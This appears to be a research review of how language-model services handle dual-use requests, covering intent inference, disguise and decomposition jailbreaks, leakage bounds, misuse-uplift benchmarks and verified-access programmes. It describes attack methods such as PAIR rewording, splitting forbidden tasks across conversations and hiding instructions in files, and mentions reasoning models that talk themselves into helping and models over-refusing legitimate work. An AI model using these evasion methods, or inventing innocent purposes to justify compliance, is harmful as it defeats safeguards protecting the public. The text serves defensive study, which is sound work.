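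Xu and colleagues also had the models rate how closely each kind of attack resembled normal requests. Attacks rated as more normal generally passed the filter more often. This is a correlation across only eight methods that differ in many other ways, and no people checked the ratings. The team also built an attack that adds ordinary-looking detail. A filter that knew the attack's pattern blocked most of these requests, but the researchers did not measure how many honest requests it would block.

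### What people want a model to answer

In the same study, 95 people considered seven requests that either an honest or a malicious person might send. The researchers told them that refusing could turn away honest users and that answering could help malicious ones.

About half of respondents wanted the model to answer questions about the tactics of emotional manipulators, common scams, how a burglar had carried out a break-in, and how scammers obtain personal data. Between 13% and 23% wanted it to refuse, depending on the question. When the question was how hackers had broken into a website, 23% favoured an answer and 35% opposed one. When it was how someone had made a bomb in a school laboratory, 66% preferred a refusal.

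Respondents generally wanted refusals more often as the possible harm grew, as a sensible weighing of harms would recommend. But 73% wanted a refusal when a parent asked which pornographic sites to block, even though a list of such sites would do far less damage than instructions for a bomb. These respondents may have disliked the subject or doubted the parent's story.

Two thirds of the respondents also reported that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The survey is small and covered only whether a model should respond, not what a safe response would contain. But it shows that refusing every request that could have a harmful use would disappoint many people.

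### The concealment game

An attacker can search for a wording that hides the purpose. Wu, Umrawal and Varshney (2025), in *Concealment of Intent*, describe this search as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker has a harmful aim and chooses a disguise for it, which is a style or framing such as metaphor.
2. The attacker writes a request that combines the aim and the disguise, and the model answers it.
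3. The defender's filter reads the request and the answer, and either blocks the exchange or lets it through.

The attacker gains 1 if the exchange gets through and 0 if the filter blocks it. The defender tries to minimize the attacker's average gain. The filter has an accuracy between 0 and 1 for each combination of aim and disguise, and these accuracies can add up to at most a fixed capacity c. At that limit, the defender can improve the filter on one combination only by weakening it on another.

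The attacker probes the filter and uses whichever disguise it detects least often. The defender therefore does best by guarding all the disguises for an aim equally. With A equally common aims and S disguises, the share of attacks that get through is

1 − c / (A × S)

Ten aims and ten disguises make 100 possible attacks, so a filter that can recognise only 80 of them lets 20% through. If the attacker finds 90 more disguises and the filter's capacity stays the same, 92% get through. The attacker can also combine disguises. Ten disguises make 45 pairs, and an attacker who uses pairs succeeds 82% of the time. Inventing a disguise usually takes less effort than training a filter to recognise it, so the attacker has the advantage.

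The paper also gives a formula for aims that are not equally common, which assumes the defender divides its capacity in proportion to how common each aim is. The defender would stop more attacks by concentrating on the most common aim. Extra disguises help the attacker in both cases.

In a small experiment on GPT-3.5, an old model, a helpful answer got past the filter 20% of the time when the attacker had two disguises to choose from, 31% with five and 45% with ten. Combining two disguises in one request raised the rate to 50%.

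The game probably overstates the attacker's advantage, because it assumes that learning to spot an aim in one disguise doesn't help the filter spot it in another, whereas real classifiers generalise to some extent. It also leaves out honest users, so the defender loses nothing by blocking a landlord. It understates the problem in another way by assuming that a filter with enough capacity could detect any disguise. If a burglar and a landlord sent the same sentence, no filter could tell them apart, whatever its capacity.

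The researchers propose misleading the attacker during the search. The defender might appear to accept a malicious request but return a harmless, useless answer, so that the attacker wrongly concludes that the disguise works and keeps using it. The defender then has to guard only one disguise for each aim. In tests on four models, this reduced the attack's success by 40–71%. However, the researchers directed the attacker to the best-guarded combinations themselves and did not test whether a real attacker would fall for the trick. An honest landlord who used the same wording would also get the useless answer.

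### Can a model learn to infer intent?

Many attackers are less careful than the one in the game, and their wording often reveals their intent. Two studies show that models can learn to notice such wording.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained three models to write a short statement of what the user wants before they answer. The training data for the two open models contained only 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The researchers then used an attack called PAIR, in which a second language model rewords a harmful request until it works.

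| Model | PAIR's success rate before training | After training | Average harm score (1–10) before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 19% | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 22% | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 40% | 9.9 | 6.5 |

The Llama model and GPT-4.1 mini also refused fewer harmless requests after training, so the gain did not come only from extra caution. But an attack counted as successful only if the answer received the maximum harm score. GPT-4.1 mini's average score of 6.5 suggests that many of its remaining answers still gave the attacker some help.

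Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues set out to build a better safety classifier in *Paved with True Intents* (2026). Annotators read 1,275 difficult prompts, described each user's intent in one sentence, and labelled each prompt safe or harmful. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this data, rewarding it for the right label and for a description of the intent that matched the annotator's.

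The new classifier had an average F1 score of 0.836 across five benchmarks, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4, a much larger model without this training. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1. When training rewarded only the right label, the score was 0.818, so most of the advantage over GPT-5.4 came from also rewarding a correct description of the intent.

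The task was hard for people too. Two annotators' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.55, about midway between chance and perfect agreement. On three sets of prompts, about 30% of the errors made with a simpler training method remained with all three more advanced methods, including errors on dual-use requests.

Both studies tested how well a model detects cues in the text. The annotators saw only the prompt, so they could only make a careful guess at the sender's intent. If a burglar had written the landlord's question, they would still have labelled it safe, and a classifier that agreed with them would have been scored as correct. PAIR starts from an openly harmful request and rewords it to get an answer, so the new versions often keep traces of the original.

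Training a model to infer intent is therefore worthwhile, because many attackers leave cues in their requests and the training reduces errors where they do. It does not stop an attacker who removes the cues, but that attacker is limited to the answers an honest person would get. A burglar, for example, learns why common locks fail but not how to open a particular neighbour's door unnoticed. The danger is greatest in subjects where the ordinary answer is all a malicious person needs.

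### Weighing the likely senders

A model that can't identify the sender can still consider everyone who might send the same message and choose the response that does the most good across all of them. By the earlier decision rule, if helping a burglar does 100 times as much harm as helping a landlord does good, the model should help if fewer than 1 in 101 senders are burglars. With the earlier figures, it would explain why the lock fails, since 0.1% of the people who ask about that are burglars, but it would not describe a method that leaves no marks, since about 2% of the people who ask for one are burglars.

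More reasoning helps the model estimate who usually asks such questions, how much damage a malicious reader could do, and whether the answer adds anything to what a quick search would find. It can also correct errors in these estimates, even though the model still won't know who sent the message.

Reasoning about senders can also lead a model to help when it shouldn't. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that convince themselves to help by assuming a harmless purpose that the request never mentions. In one trace, the model suggested that the user might want the material for storytelling. A model can imagine an innocent sender for almost any request, so its decision should depend on how common such senders are.

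The mix of senders can also change. If people learn that a model freely answers a certain question, more people with bad intentions will ask it that question. A model that sees one conversation at a time can't detect this change, so it depends on the developer for a realistic estimate of the mix.

### How much detail to give

The model can also give a high-level answer that stays on the topic but leaves out the details, instead of fully helping or refusing. *OpenSafeIntent* tested this with 20 models on 115 dual-use tasks. An automated grader judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the answers that addressed the request directly. High-level answers could still reveal weak points or a useful strategy.

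Answers that first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with it were unsafe only 19% of the time. For the question about the lock, such an answer might explain how to choose and fit a stronger lock, which would help a landlord who wants to improve the door but not one who is locked out.

The models chose which type of answer to give, so part of the difference may exist because some requests are easier than others to turn into a safe task. The grader also seems to have rated harm on dual-use requests lower than human raters did. If so, the true rates are higher. On average, only 53% of the dual-use requests got safe answers in all five wordings that the researchers tried.

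People dislike partial answers less than refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to imagine a harmless or malicious reason for sending a neutral question, then showed them a response. Partial answers, which gave general information but no usable specifics, drew less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals. The imagined reason had almost no effect on how people felt about the response. Yet the nine models in the study rarely gave partial answers, and the reward models that developers use in training often ranked those answers last.

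The two studies recommend slightly different things. Users like general information on the original topic, but OpenSafeIntent suggests that it often isn't safe. Zheng and colleagues found that people liked partial answers more than responses that declined the request and offered a related topic. Neither study tested whether users would accept a concrete answer to a safer task if the model gave it without an explicit refusal.

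### Why asking about purpose adds little

The model could ask the sender why they want to know. Gupta and Tanwisuth included system prompts that told models to ask a clarifying question when the intent was unclear. Under these prompts, d′, a measure of how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, averaged 2.28, compared with 2.46 under prompts that told models to answer directly. The test ended with the model's first reply and counted a clarifying question as not refusing, so it didn't measure how much the user's answer would have helped.

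A hostile sender's answer would probably tell the model very little, like the scammer's claim that the shop is real, and game theory explains why. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can enforce its truth. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), a game-theory paper about costly reassurance in conflicts, includes a variant of its model in which one side can send such messages. It proves that they carry no information, because every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate more. Likewise, burglars want a full answer as much as landlords do, so both will write "I am the landlord" if that gets them one.

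According to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want similar enough things. A carer who wants to give the right dose has good reason to answer a question about the prescription truthfully. Asking such questions therefore helps honest users whose requests were unclear, and it may catch malicious users who answer carelessly.

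Current models give unverified claims a lot of weight. When Zheng and colleagues added a harmless motive to a neutral question, models often complied, and when they added a malicious one, the same models often refused or held back. Taking an admitted bad purpose seriously makes sense, because few honest people would claim one. But anyone can claim a good purpose, so a burglar can get a better answer by adding one sentence.

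The proof depends on the message being equally hard for every sender to produce. Peace Talk and Conflict Traps also shows that even a very small difference in difficulty between types of sender can make messages partly informative. A landlord can describe the building and the tenancy from memory, while a burglar has to make them up, but a language model can now write the burglar a convincing story in seconds. A claim that someone other than the sender has confirmed is much harder to fake.

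## What if every request is harmless and only the combination is dangerous?

Someone can get harmful help from a model that behaves properly in every conversation by splitting the request across several of them. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who asks, in separate conversations, how a battery's chemistry affects its output, how to work out the torque of a motor, and how to calibrate a sensor. Students and hobbyists often ask such questions. But a person who saves all three answers has much of what they need to build a robot, although none of the questions mentioned one.

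In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a goal that the model would refuse to help with into harmless-looking questions, often asks them in separate conversations, and combines the answers outside the model. The espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025 also split its work into small tasks. One answer may be useless on its own, so even a careful estimate of what a malicious reader could do with it comes out low. By contrast, a burglar who asks the same question about door locks that a landlord might ask gains something from a single answer.

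### Why a perfect judge of single requests fails

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, set three conditions for a task that an attacker would want to split:

- The service refuses the task when someone asks for it directly.
- The attacker's own model can't complete the task without help from the service.
- The attacker's model can split the task into several requests, each of which the service ought to allow if it sees that request alone.

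If each request is harmless on its own, a judge that classifies every request correctly will allow all the pieces. Sun and colleagues conclude that better classification of the current request can't solve the problem. They built 91 tasks that models refuse, which together need 365 distinct pieces of functionality. To represent honest users, they collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces, about 31 for each. A service that blocked the pieces would turn away these users too.

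This is an information-limited failure, as defined earlier. Whether helping is harmful depends on what else the sender has asked and what they will do with the answers, and the model can't determine either from a single request, however long it thinks.

Refusing some of the pieces at random does little to stop the attack. If a model refuses 10% of requests for such pieces and a task needs five of them, the attacker gets all five 59% of the time (0.9^5). If the attacker retries each refused request once, and the refusals are independent, that rises to 95%. The model also refuses one in ten honest requests for the same pieces.

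Classifiers built to detect unsafe requests also miss most of the steps. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as falsifying a company's records, and had GPT-4o split each into about six steps. Three safety classifiers, given one step at a time, labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the steps harmless. Leading agents often refused the whole tasks but seldom the individual steps.

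Some of these steps were harmful on their own. One of the splitting methods hides a harmful instruction in a file, then tells the agent in a later step to act on the file. A judge that opened the file could have noticed the instruction, so more careful checking might have stopped some of these attacks. It would not stop an attack whose steps are all completely ordinary.

### Why checking outputs one by one is not enough

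Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early theoretical account of the problem, under the name "mosaic prompts". They write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Here the e's are pieces that the rules permit, and S is the structure, the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. A filter can enforce a rule about each piece, but the user supplies the structure afterwards, so it never passes through the filter. Every text can be broken down this way, since every text consists of letters and a useful model must be able to write letters.

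In an extreme version of the argument, the filter permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". A capable model could convert a forbidden text into zeros and ones and reveal one digit per conversation through its choice of reply. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight digits per character, would take 8,000 conversations. Under these assumptions, a filter on outputs is secure only if it permits a single reply. The assumptions are strong, because the model has to do the conversion without error, and a filter on inputs has to let through some very strange requests.

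The attacker must already know the structure. Someone who asks for letters one at a time to spell out a forbidden text must already have the text, and so learns nothing. The practical danger comes from pieces large enough to teach the attacker something and small enough to look innocent. Isaac Asimov imagined a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in which several robots each perform a seemingly innocent act and together poison a person.

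### A limit on leaks, and what it costs

A developer could accept that every answer reveals a little and try to limit the total. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much an attacker learns about the right answer to a forbidden question. If the attacker gives the right answer a probability of p₀ before talking to the model and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

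p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

An attacker who starts by guessing among four options and ends up 90% sure has gained 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. Multiplying by p₁, the final probability, keeps the measure small when the attacker remains ignorant. A ninefold increase from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98, but one from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02.

Suppose a defence guarantees that the expected leakage from any one answer is at most ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that after k questions the total is at most k × ε, plus a term for answers that depend on one another. The extra term disappears when the answers are independent given what the attacker already believed. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the developer therefore has to reduce ε as the number of questions grows.

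They describe one defence that gives such a guarantee. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and a blank reply otherwise, where

t = min(ε / I_max, 1)

and I_max is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak. Suppose the developer wants a total leakage of at most 1 over 100 questions, so that ε is 0.01, and the worst single answer could leak 0.5. Then t is 0.02. Wherever the defence applies, honest users also get a real answer only 2% of the time.

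They also prove a limit that applies to every defence with this guarantee, not just the one that returns blanks. Roughly, honest users can still learn a lot if their questions have little to do with the forbidden subject, but much less if their questions are close to it. For example, such a defence might make the model nearly useless to a toxicology student, though a poet would hardly notice it.

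These results describe a trade-off more than a deployable defence. To set t, a developer would need to know the worst leak any question could cause, whatever the attacker already knows, and there is no obvious way to calculate that for a real model. The guarantee also covers only a fixed number of questions, so the service has to know how many one person has asked.

In a small experiment, attacking models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questioned a larger model that had a safety filter on its inputs and outputs. On biology questions, leakage averaged 0.95 when the 7-billion-parameter attacker split its questions and 0.43 when it used PAIR, which keeps rewording one request. Splitting also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. The advantage was smaller on chemistry questions, where the difference for this attacker could have been chance.

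### Risk already latent in the training data

Better models may give attackers better pieces. The August 2026 theorem from Liao and colleagues concerns a model that learns to imitate the answers implied by its training data. They compare two probabilities. P_model is the chance that someone who combines the model's answers to k permitted questions ends up with something forbidden. P_data is the same chance if the answers came from a perfect imitation of the training data. The theorem is

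|P_model − P_data| ≤ √(k × Δ / 2)

The symbol Δ stands for the model's excess loss on permitted questions, which is how much worse it predicts an answer than the perfect imitation would. The proof has four steps:

1. Excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sources of answers, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
2. The model gives each answer independently, so the divergences add up to k × Δ.
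3. Combining the answers can't increase the total, by a form of the data-processing inequality.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have a divergence of D, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D / 2).

Suppose there are five questions and P_data is 60%. If Δ is 0.02, the bound is about 22 percentage points, so the model's combined risk lies between 38% and 82%. If Δ falls to 0.002, the bound shrinks to 7 points and the range to 53–67%. As the model improves, its combined risk must approach P_data. The theorem doesn't imply that this risk is high, or that it always rises as models grow. If the training data lack the ingredients for a forbidden result, P_data is low, and imitating the data more closely doesn't make the model more dangerous.

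The bound is probably too loose to be informative for real models. It covers the loss on a whole answer, so a 100-token answer with an excess loss of only 0.01 per token has a Δ of 1. Five such answers give a bound of about 1.6, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. For five answers of this length, the bound is informative only if the excess loss is below 0.004 per token. Safety training also deliberately moves a model away from its training data, which the theorem accounts for only through a larger Δ.

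The researchers used harmless material to test whether larger models are better at assembling scattered facts. They broke 100 how-to instructions into separate facts, added the facts to a training text and left out the instructions. Among small models trained on this text, wider ones gave the missing instructions a higher probability, and their lead over a matched control also grew with width. This supports the idea, although these models were tiny by current standards.

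### Measuring how much the model adds

An attack that gets a harmful answer from a strong model matters less if the attacker could have had the same answer from a weak one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore measure misuse uplift:

uplift = r_attack − r_weak

The first term is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with help from a strong model that has safeguards. The second is the share a weak model without safeguards completes when the attacker asks it directly.

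Existing tests were poorly suited to measuring this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading test of hazardous knowledge without refusing, so an attacker would have no reason to split those questions into harmless parts. In another test, weak models could already do most of the tasks. The researchers therefore filtered a large pool for questions that weak models get wrong and that strong models could answer but refuse to.

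| Filter | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from an existing test to be more harmful | 4,800 |
| Three strong models agreed on the answer | 4,042 |
| Safety-trained Claude models refused to answer | 1,227 |
| Two weak models got the answer wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The remaining 50 questions, about 1% of the pool, are multiple-choice and cover biology. A smaller set covers cybersecurity. In the attack, a weak model (Qwen2.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters) split each question into smaller ones, the strong model answered them, and the weak model used the replies to choose an option. An improved version split each question into more pieces and used a weak model trained to do the splitting.

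| Strong model | Asked directly | Best other jailbreak | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 resisted ordinary jailbreaks far better than the other models, but not decomposition. Against either Claude model, decomposition was not clearly more effective than the best jailbreak, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro it was less effective. This suggests that decomposition matters most for the models that are hardest to attack in other ways.

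GPT-5's direct score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because refusals count as wrong answers. The gap of 44 to 49 percentage points between that score and the attack's therefore overstates how much GPT-5 helped. Qwen2.5-7B scored 28–33% when it did all the work itself, so the uplift from GPT-5 was roughly 12 to 23 points. Uplift on the cybersecurity questions was even smaller.

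GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the weak model's questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%, probably because many of the questions still showed signs of the harmful purpose. Better judgment of single requests can therefore stop an attacker who splits a task clumsily, but a more skilful one would leave fewer signs to find.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether splitting works only because it makes the models do more thinking in total. On questions the strong model would answer directly, splitting lowered accuracy. The gain on the refused questions therefore came from getting past the refusals.

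The benchmark has only 50 questions, so each one is worth two percentage points. Its answer key came from agreement among three models, and no biologists checked it. Picking the right option is also much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

### Six hundred harmful goals

Liao and colleagues collected 600 harmful open-ended goals instead of multiple-choice questions, with 50 in each of 12 areas such as finance, healthcare and public safety. An open model without its usual refusals split each goal into five questions and reworded them to sound neutral. The model under test answered each question separately. The open model then combined the five answers, under instructions to add nothing of its own. Each of the eight models tested answered 3,000 questions, and the rest of the setup stayed the same.

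| Model | Refused fully | Refused partly | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.6% |

GPT-5.2 was cautious more often than any other model, but it usually still gave useful information. In one case, it declined to help keep a false emergency alert believable, then listed what makes genuine public warnings credible. The list is good advice for an emergency service, but it also answers the attacker's question.

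A full refusal leaves a gap that the combining model can't fill. If refusals were spread evenly, an attacker would lose at least one of the five pieces for 44% of goals with DeepSeek-Chat but only 9% with GPT-5.2. Four language models compared the combined results and tended to rate those built from DeepSeek-Chat's answers as less useful to an attacker. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, they usually rated the results from larger models as more useful.

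Partial refusals, as in OpenAI's safe completions, are often the right response to a single dual-use request. But an attacker who splits a harmful task across several requests can exploit them by keeping the helpful part of each reply and discarding the warnings.

The evidence from this study is weaker than its size suggests. All four judges chose the same winner between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B for only 20.5% of goals. On a separate scale from 0 to 1, results built from GPT-5.2's answers scored 0.98, and those from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 0.85. That scale rewards convincing, specific text, so it may score confident mistakes highly. The study also didn't test what the combining model could do alone or what each model would have given if asked directly, so it can't show misuse uplift.

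### The same pieces with more or less context

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon. They delivered the same parts of each project in three ways.

| How the attacker delivered the parts | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One after another in a single conversation | 26% |
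| Each in a separate conversation | 37.4% |

An AI judge counted an attempt as a success if it produced at least half of the components the project needed. The models also refused less often when the parts were in separate conversations. The comparison keeps the task the same and changes how much of it the model can see, so the rise from 26% to 37.4% is a fairly direct measure of how much the missing context weakens the defense.

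Extra thinking should help when all the parts are in one prompt, as it did in the earlier tests where models had to piece together a harmful purpose from a long input. When the parts are in separate conversations, the model can't piece them together because it never sees them all.

Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were only two projects, so it is hard to tell whether those models are more robust in general or just on these subjects.

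### Two cases outside the laboratory

Brown and colleagues cite news reports about an attack in Las Vegas in January 2025, in which a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a hotel, causing one death and seven injuries. According to these reports, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb.

The case fits the pattern only loosely. Nothing in this account suggests that he split up a question to avoid a refusal, and he could probably have found such facts with a search engine. The case is better evidence that ordinary-looking questions can be used in an attack than that the model made this attack possible.

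The other case comes from a February 2025 OpenAI report on people who tried to get remote jobs under false identities. They used language models at each step of recruitment, for instance to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help, and nothing in a cover letter reveals that the applicant's name is false.

In this case the harm comes more from the false identity than from any combination of answers, so the case resembles the scammer's delivery-address email more than the robot. But a series of requests can still reveal something that one request can't, as when a user who looked like any other job-seeker asks for dozens of cover letters under different names.

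### Does an attacker who can split a task still need the model?

Someone who can divide a harmful task into the right questions seems to understand it already, and so not to need the models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, accept part of this objection, since an attacker who could produce the harmful result alone gains nothing from the models. They argue that an attacker does gain from them when he wants to automate the work, or when the models can do things that no human attacker can.

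One experiment shows that knowing the parts of a task is different from being able to do them. The goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a strong model, refused to write it, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, usually wasn't capable enough. When Claude wrote a secure program without being told about the flaw and Llama then added the flaw, 43% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 3% or less for either model alone. GPT-4 judged the results, and all of these models are old.

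The biology benchmark results are more direct evidence against the objection, because the weak model that split the questions scored little better than guessing when it tried to answer them itself. Practising on 700 harmless exam questions made it better at splitting but did not improve its own answers.

The objection applies more strongly to the tests by Isak and Dressman, in which an expert split each project into parts. Their figures show what a knowledgeable attacker could get from the model, and such an attacker may need it less.

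It also has force when the attacker has a good model without safeguards. Brown and colleagues repeated their attack using stronger open models to do the splitting and combining.

| Attacker's own model | Score alone | With GPT-5's answers | With Gemini 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28–33% | 45–51% | 79–82% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

GPT-5 did not measurably improve the largest of these open models, though Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points. The researchers had chosen questions that much smaller models get wrong, so a strong open model had less room to improve. The guarded models might have helped more on harder questions.

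Open models have historically trailed proprietary ones by at least six months, according to the same paper. Decomposition should therefore help attackers most with tasks that leading models have only recently become able to do. A guarded model can also be useful to an attacker who has an equally capable open model, because the provider may have much faster hardware or better tools.

This affects how cautious a model should be with an innocent-looking piece of a task. Suppose that helping a malicious user is again 500 times as bad as refusing an honest one, but attackers could get the same piece from an open model nine times out of ten. Refusing then prevents only a tenth of the harm, so the ratio falls to 50, and the model should refuse only if more than 1 in 51 senders is malicious, rather than 1 in 501. For a piece that only the newest guarded models can supply, the ratio stays at 500,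 and the model's greater caution means it refuses more of the honest users who need that piece.

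## What do identity checks and verified context add?

A model can't tell the landlord from the burglar when both send the same words, but the service that runs the model may be able to check the sender's identity. If honest people pass the check more often than malicious ones, the result adds to X, the information the decision can use. This lowers the minimum possible loss, which more reasoning about the words alone can't do.

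In the earlier example, a million people send the same message and 1,000 of them are malicious. Suppose 90% of the honest senders and 5% of the malicious ones pass a check.

| Group | Honest senders | Malicious senders | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 899,100 | 50 | 1 in about 18,000 |
| Not verified | 99,900 | 950 | 1 in about 106 |

Helping an honest user is again worth 1 and helping a malicious one −500, so helping is better than refusing when fewer than 1 in 501 users are malicious. The malicious share is far below that limit among verified users and far above it among the rest, so the best rule helps only verified users. It helps 50 malicious users instead of 1,000, but it also turns away 99,900 honest ones. The net value rises from 499,000 to 874,100, and L*, the lowest average loss that any rule can reach, falls from 0.5 to about 0.125 per request.

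The check matters more when the harm is greater. With a harm of 5,000 per malicious user, the best rule without a check is to refuse everyone. With the check, serving only verified users gives a net benefit of 899,100 − 250,000 = 649,100. If the harm exceeds about 18,000, serving even verified users does more harm than good, and the service needs a stricter check.

The value of an identity check depends on how many honest people take it. If 10% of honest people and 5% of malicious people passed, passing would only halve the odds that someone is malicious. Few people would send a photo of their passport to ask a question about door locks. Identity checks therefore suit subjects in which professionals often need risky help, and AI companies have built them mainly for cybersecurity and biology.

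### Verified context and claimed context

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that whether many requests are harmful depends on who made them and why. It proposes that a service detect such requests and obtain real-world context about the user before deciding how to respond. It matters whether that context is claimed, meaning the user wrote it about themselves, or verified, meaning it comes from a source the user doesn't control, such as a company register.

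| What the service wants to know | Claimed context | Verified context |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The user writes that they work for a security firm | A government ID, or a company registration that the service looks up |
| Who runs the system | The user writes that the server is theirs | The user completes a step that only its administrator could complete |
| Whether the owner agreed to a test | The user writes that the client approved it | The client confirms it directly |
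| What the user will do with the answer | The user describes a good purpose | Usually nothing at the time of the request |

The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 posed as security firms. A service that required a registered company or a known client before relaxing its safeguards would not have accepted that claim alone.

The verified fact also has to reach the service by a route that the user can't write to, because any attacker can type that they are a verified researcher. OpenAI attaches approval to an account or project. A customer can ask for looser safeguards in a request, but gets them only if OpenAI has approved that account or project.

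A technical check can also show that someone controls a system. Anthropic asks customers who use Claude through a cloud provider to run a command showing that they administer the cloud account, according to the support page for its *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic uses this step to link accounts, not to approve targets. A similar step could show that someone controls the system they want to test, which an identity document can't do.

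### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched the best-known programme of this kind on 5 February 2026 because restrictions meant to stop intruders had got in the way of honest work, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from a programmer who will fix them or from an intruder who will exploit them. Six months later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still met high refusal rates across leading models.

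In April, OpenAI added tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model.

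The programme is now called Daybreak, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates to May. Since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and only organisations can apply. Access to the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red.

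Individuals prove who they are with a government ID, which the verification company Persona checks. OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of the user's device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that identity verification links a real person to an account, while a separate step protects the account afterwards. For that step, OpenAI requires a hardware security key, a small physical device that holds the login credential and prevents copying. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count.

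In August, OpenAI announced that all individual members would need a key from 1 September 2026, but its support page for Daybreak now gives existing members until 1 October. Organisations follow a separate process.

OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but OpenAI expects them to reduce the risk meaningfully in combination with its other safeguards. The calculation above also suggests that some misuse will remain, since 50 malicious users pass even a fairly good check.

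### How verified users' answers change

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to identical requests at different levels of access. When a user asked for working attack code for an already published vulnerability, ordinary GPT-5.5 either had the request blocked or offered defensive tools instead. With trusted access, the model wrote the code. When the user asked to try the attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered only defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tried it on a local test service. Because the requests were the same, the differences came from the access and not from a closer reading of the words. OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate how the programme should work, so they don't show how reliably it does.

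OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the results of a larger internal test of how often models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

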